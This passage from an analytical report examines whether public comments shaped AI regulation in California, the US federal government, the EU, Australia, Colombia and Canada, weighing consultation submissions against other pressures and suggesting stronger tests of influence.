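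The most important change narrowed which software the rules cover. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the definition included technology that replaces human decisions or "substantially facilitates" them. The final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces them, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Suppose software ranks job applicants, and a manager studies the ranking, reads the applications and decides whom to hire. The draft would probably have covered this software, but the final rules do not.

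The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes between the proposal and the final text, with a reason for each. The table shows some of them.

| Subject | Proposal | Final rules | Agency's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces them | Comments asking for a narrower definition, closer to those elsewhere |
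| Advertising based on people's online behaviour | Covered | Not covered | Simpler for businesses |
| Decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Covered | Removed from the list of significant decisions | Simpler for businesses |
| Date for complying with the rules on automated decisions | No extra time | 1 January 2027 | Comments asking for more time |
| Sending a full risk assessment to officials on request | Within 10 business days | Within 30 calendar days | Comments asking for more time |
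| Observing people in public | Risk assessment for any publicly accessible place | Only for sensitive places, such as clinics and food pantries | Simpler for businesses, with comments helping to define the places |
| People who opt out of an automated decision | No duty to explain what happens instead | Business must explain the alternative process | Comments suggesting the addition |

Most of these changes reduced businesses' duties. CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reports that agency staff estimated the May revision would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The last change in the table instead gives consumers more information.

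The agency credits "public comments" for several changes but does not name the commenters in the passages explaining those changes. CalMatters reports that businesses and their representatives had sent 90% of the comments on early drafts before the agency held listening sessions around the state in 2024. Those comments came before the formal comment period, so the figure does not apply to it.

Two letters sent to the California Privacy Protection Agency during the formal comment period show how differently people wrote. An individual urged the agency to adopt the draft because unaccountable algorithms increasingly influence housing, education and jobs. A company that provides virtual assistants objected to specific duties, including one to disclose "parameters that affect the output" of a system. The final rules instead require businesses to disclose the categories of personal information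 that affect the output, and the agency explained that it wanted businesses to disclose less detail.

The company cannot claim sole credit for this change, because other businesses may have made the same objection. The individual's letter asked the agency to keep the draft as it was, so comparing the draft with the final text would not show whether the letter had any effect.

### How California answered the second round

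The May revision drew another 575 pages of comments from 70 entities, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered them in *FSOR Appendix B*. Nine comments were complaints that the new definition could still cover ordinary, decades-old business tools. Seven others were complaints that companies could now escape the rules by giving a person a token role, which the commenters said businesses had done under a New York City law on hiring software. The agency disagreed with both groups.

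The agency also refused requests to restore the definitions of behavioural advertising and deepfakes. One commenter feared that deleting the term "artificial intelligence" would let companies claim that their systems were AI and therefore exempt. The agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that fits the definition, whatever a company calls it. It took the concern seriously and gave a sound answer, but did not change the text.

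One exchange did change the rules. According to six comments, the definition's phrase "includes profiling" might cover software that tracks people's behaviour without deciding anything. One suggestion was to limit the phrase to profiling "that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency first replied that it disagreed and that no further clarification was necessary, but then reported that it had changed the text. The new wording is almost identical to the suggestion.

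Of the cases here, this one shows a submission's influence most clearly, because officials were unlikely to add that phrase at that point by chance. The agency classed the change as non-substantial, so the commenters got clearer wording, but the duty stayed the same. Anyone who classifies agencies' answers by their opening words would also record this answer as a refusal.

The agency's refusal of requests from both sides in the second round can look more balanced than it was, because the agency had already moved the rules a long way towards what businesses wanted, and refusing everyone kept them there. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reports that industry groups and residents both criticised the final vote. The agency also had a practical reason to refuse, since it had to finish by November and another substantial change would have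 required another round of comments.

### Was it the comments or the governor?

California passes the first three tests, but several other strong causes could also explain the change. In an April 2025 letter, Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to scale back its draft, warning of unintended consequences and substantial costs. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* quotes the letter, in which Newsom also says his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff over the previous year. A researcher who read only the public comments would miss those conversations.

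Legislators and business groups were pressing for the same thing. Two leaders whom observers considered friendly to consumers had left the agency, one of them the board member who led the drafting of the AI rules. Another board member, Alastair Mactaggart, worried that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits or persuade Congress to override California's protections.

The governor's letter became public after the comment period had closed and the board had discussed the comments. According to CalMatters, the letter supported an existing proposal to roll back the rules. It therefore didn't prompt the proposal, though it may have helped secure the unanimous vote. About a week before the letter, nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups had written to the agency urging it to keep regulating AI. The board mostly did what businesses, legislators and the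 governor asked instead.

The comments are a better explanation for the small changes to the rules than for the large cut in their scope. That cut had so many powerful supporters that it might well have happened without a single formal comment. But the governor's office seems unlikely to have pressed for a longer deadline for sending documents or for permission to combine two privacy notices.

### Two American consultations without a draft

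NTIA had not published a proposal before the American consultation on open model weights, so its final report has no earlier version to be compared with. The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models rather than restrict them immediately. Many respondents had wanted the models to stay available, so the recommendation may pass the test of direction.

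Aaronson and Moreno found that NTIA's report mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced it. By their account, the head of the agency, Alan Davidson, said in a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what it had heard.

Without an explanation from NTIA, outsiders cannot tell how much the 326 comments contributed to the outcome. NTIA's staff may have learned a great deal from them, but companies that release open models wanted the same outcome, and officials could have reached it through their own research. NTIA could have made the comments' influence much clearer with little extra work by listing the main arguments and its answer to each.

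There was no draft of the White House's AI Action Plan either. Karakanta and colleagues compared the topics in the plan with those in the submissions, and concluded that it mostly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development. Individuals' concerns about how AI affects people's lives are less prominent. For example, nearly all the individuals wrote about copyright, but the plan, published in July 2025, contains no proposal on it.

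Similar topics do not show that companies influenced the plan. Consider an invented measure of overlap, which is simpler than a real topic comparison. Company letters devote 40% of their text to exports, 50% to data centres and 10% to jobs. Individuals' letters devote 10%, 10% and 80% to the same topics, and the plan devotes 45%, 45% and 10%. Adding up the smaller share for each topic gives

plan and companies: 40 + 45 + 10 = 95%

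plan and individuals: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30%.

The plan looks much more like the companies' letters, but the letters may not have changed anything. If the president had given a speech before the consultation that devoted 40%, 45% and 15% to these topics, the speech's overlap with the companies' letters would also be 95%. The result would be the same even if companies had asked for looser export controls and the plan had tightened them, because the measure records only subjects, not what people want done about them.

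The real plan and the real submissions both followed from President Trump's order for a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. The request for information repeated that aim, so companies had good reason to write about security and development, which officials had also been told to write about. Companies may also have met officials in private. The shared aim and any such meetings would make the documents similar.

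Low similarity is more informative. If the plan hardly mentions a subject, submissions on that subject did not persuade officials to address it there. The plan did not respond to what most individuals wrote about, but officials may still have read the letters and left copyright to the courts or Congress for reasons of their own.

A better test would trace individual proposals. A researcher could draw a random sample from IFP's list of 4,784 recommendations, check which ones appear in the plan, and remove those already present in the president's order or in officials' earlier speeches. Fewer matches would remain, but they would be much stronger evidence that submissions influenced the plan, particularly if only one or two organisations had made the proposal.

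### The European Union's AI Act

The consultation behind the EU's AI Act began in February 2020 with a questionnaire and a white paper setting out the European Commission's early plans. It received 1,215 replies. By the Commission's count, 42% of respondents wanted a new set of rules for AI, another 33% thought existing law might need changes, and 3% considered existing law sufficient. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and cited the consultation as evidence of support for rules that depend on how risky a system is.

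The Act therefore does well on direction and reasons. It does poorly on movement because the white paper had already proposed binding requirements for high-risk AI and little beyond voluntary measures for the rest. Respondents mostly endorsed the Commission's existing plan. Their support may have helped the Commission defend the plan against critics, but the Commission would probably have proposed something similar anyway.

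Submissions are more likely to have influenced the rules on facial recognition in public places. The Commission proposed only a debate about the technology in the white paper. Over a quarter of respondents wanted a ban, and the 2021 draft prohibited the police from using such systems in real time, with exceptions. Campaign groups and members of the European Parliament were also demanding a ban, so the replies were one of several pressures on the Commission.

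The consultation cannot explain much of what the Act now requires of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Legislators developed most of those rules after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the consultation closed. Consultation replies can become outdated when a law takes four years to pass.

### Australia and Colombia

Colombia published a draft of its AI roadmap, so the draft can be compared with the final version. The ministry opened the consultation on 29 January 2024, two days after it released the draft, and closed it on 6 February. One respondent reported difficulty finding the document. In the final roadmap, which appeared on 12 February, the ministry stated that citizens' opinions and suggestions had improved the text.

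Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the structure and content of the draft and did not mark any changes resulting from the consultation. The ministry told them that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included the relevant ones. Six days is enough to read 73 replies but leaves little time for serious revision. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry before it released the draft, and they may have had more influence than the people who replied to the public call. To support its claim that it included relevant comments, the ministry would need to publish a list of the changes it made and the comments that led to them.

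Australia gave much better reasons. In its interim response of January 2024, the government linked concerns to planned measures and cited particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. After respondents asked for specialised oversight, it set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI guardrails, which operated until the end of September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that the government did not change policy in response to comments. The advisory group was nonetheless a modest result that the government linked to the submissions.

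During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have encouraged people to respond to the consultation. It would also have given ministers a reason to promise safeguards even if nobody had made a submission.

Anyone checking whose requests Australia followed can find the number of respondents in each group in Aaronson and Moreno's paper, but its table and text disagree. The table lists 30 business and trade associations, or 6.7% of the 447 published submissions, while the text gives 14.3%. The table also lists 47 anonymous individuals, but the text gives 81, which is the American figure. The table is probably right, because its counts add up to 447.

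Even when submissions influence a proposal, the government may later drop it. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and consulted the public again. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead. By then the minister who had championed the guardrails had left the post, and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended putting them on hold.

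In September 2024 the government was moving towards the safeguards that many respondents had requested in 2023, but by December 2025 it had reversed course. Studies ending on those two dates would report different outcomes, both accurately, so a claim of influence should state when the research ended. The reversal matches what companies that preferred lighter regulation wanted, but this is weak evidence that their submissions caused it, because a new minister and the Productivity Commission's advice could also explain it.

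### Canada's strategy and the People's Consultation

Canada published its new national strategy, *AI for All*, in 2026, after the consultation of October 2025. It is hard to test whether the strategy moved in the direction the submissions asked for, because ISED's summary gave no counts and included calls for both more regulation and faster adoption. The government could claim that almost any strategy followed some part of it.

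Scassa contrasts the strict rules in the body of the summary with the milder measures in its conclusion. For a more demanding comparison, a researcher could hand-code a random sample of the public answers for both kinds of request and check which appear in the strategy. If the strategy includes the milder measures but not the strict rules, even though more people asked for the strict rules, the government will have followed the summary's conclusion more closely than the public's answers. The same strategy would look much more responsive if people had asked for the milder measures just as often.

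The comparison also needs a baseline of what the government favoured before the consultation opened. Ministers had already talked about adoption, investment and "Canadian AI champions", and the consultation questions repeated those aims. A promise to support Canadian companies would therefore be weak evidence that submissions had influenced policy, even if thousands of respondents had requested it. A measure that appeared in neither the ministers' speeches nor the questions would be worth tracing.

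Civil society groups that objected to the official process organised their own, the People's Consultation on AI. Its participants were also self-selected, and people who distrusted the government's consultation were probably more likely to join, so the results cannot show what most Canadians want. Comparing the two consultations can still help separate what people care about from what the government happened to ask. The wording of ISED's questions is unlikely to be the main reason for a demand that was common in both, while either the questions or the participants could explain a demand that was common only in the People's Consultation.

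It is too early to judge the effects of Canada's 2026 consultation on AI transparency. Any effects should be easier to trace than those on the strategy, because the discussion paper records what officials were considering before they read the replies. Some requests are also specific enough to recognise later, such as OpenMedia's advice to reserve notices for the moments that matter. If future Canadian rules limit notices this way, a researcher would first need to check whether the discussion paper had already suggested it, and then whether officials mention the replies.
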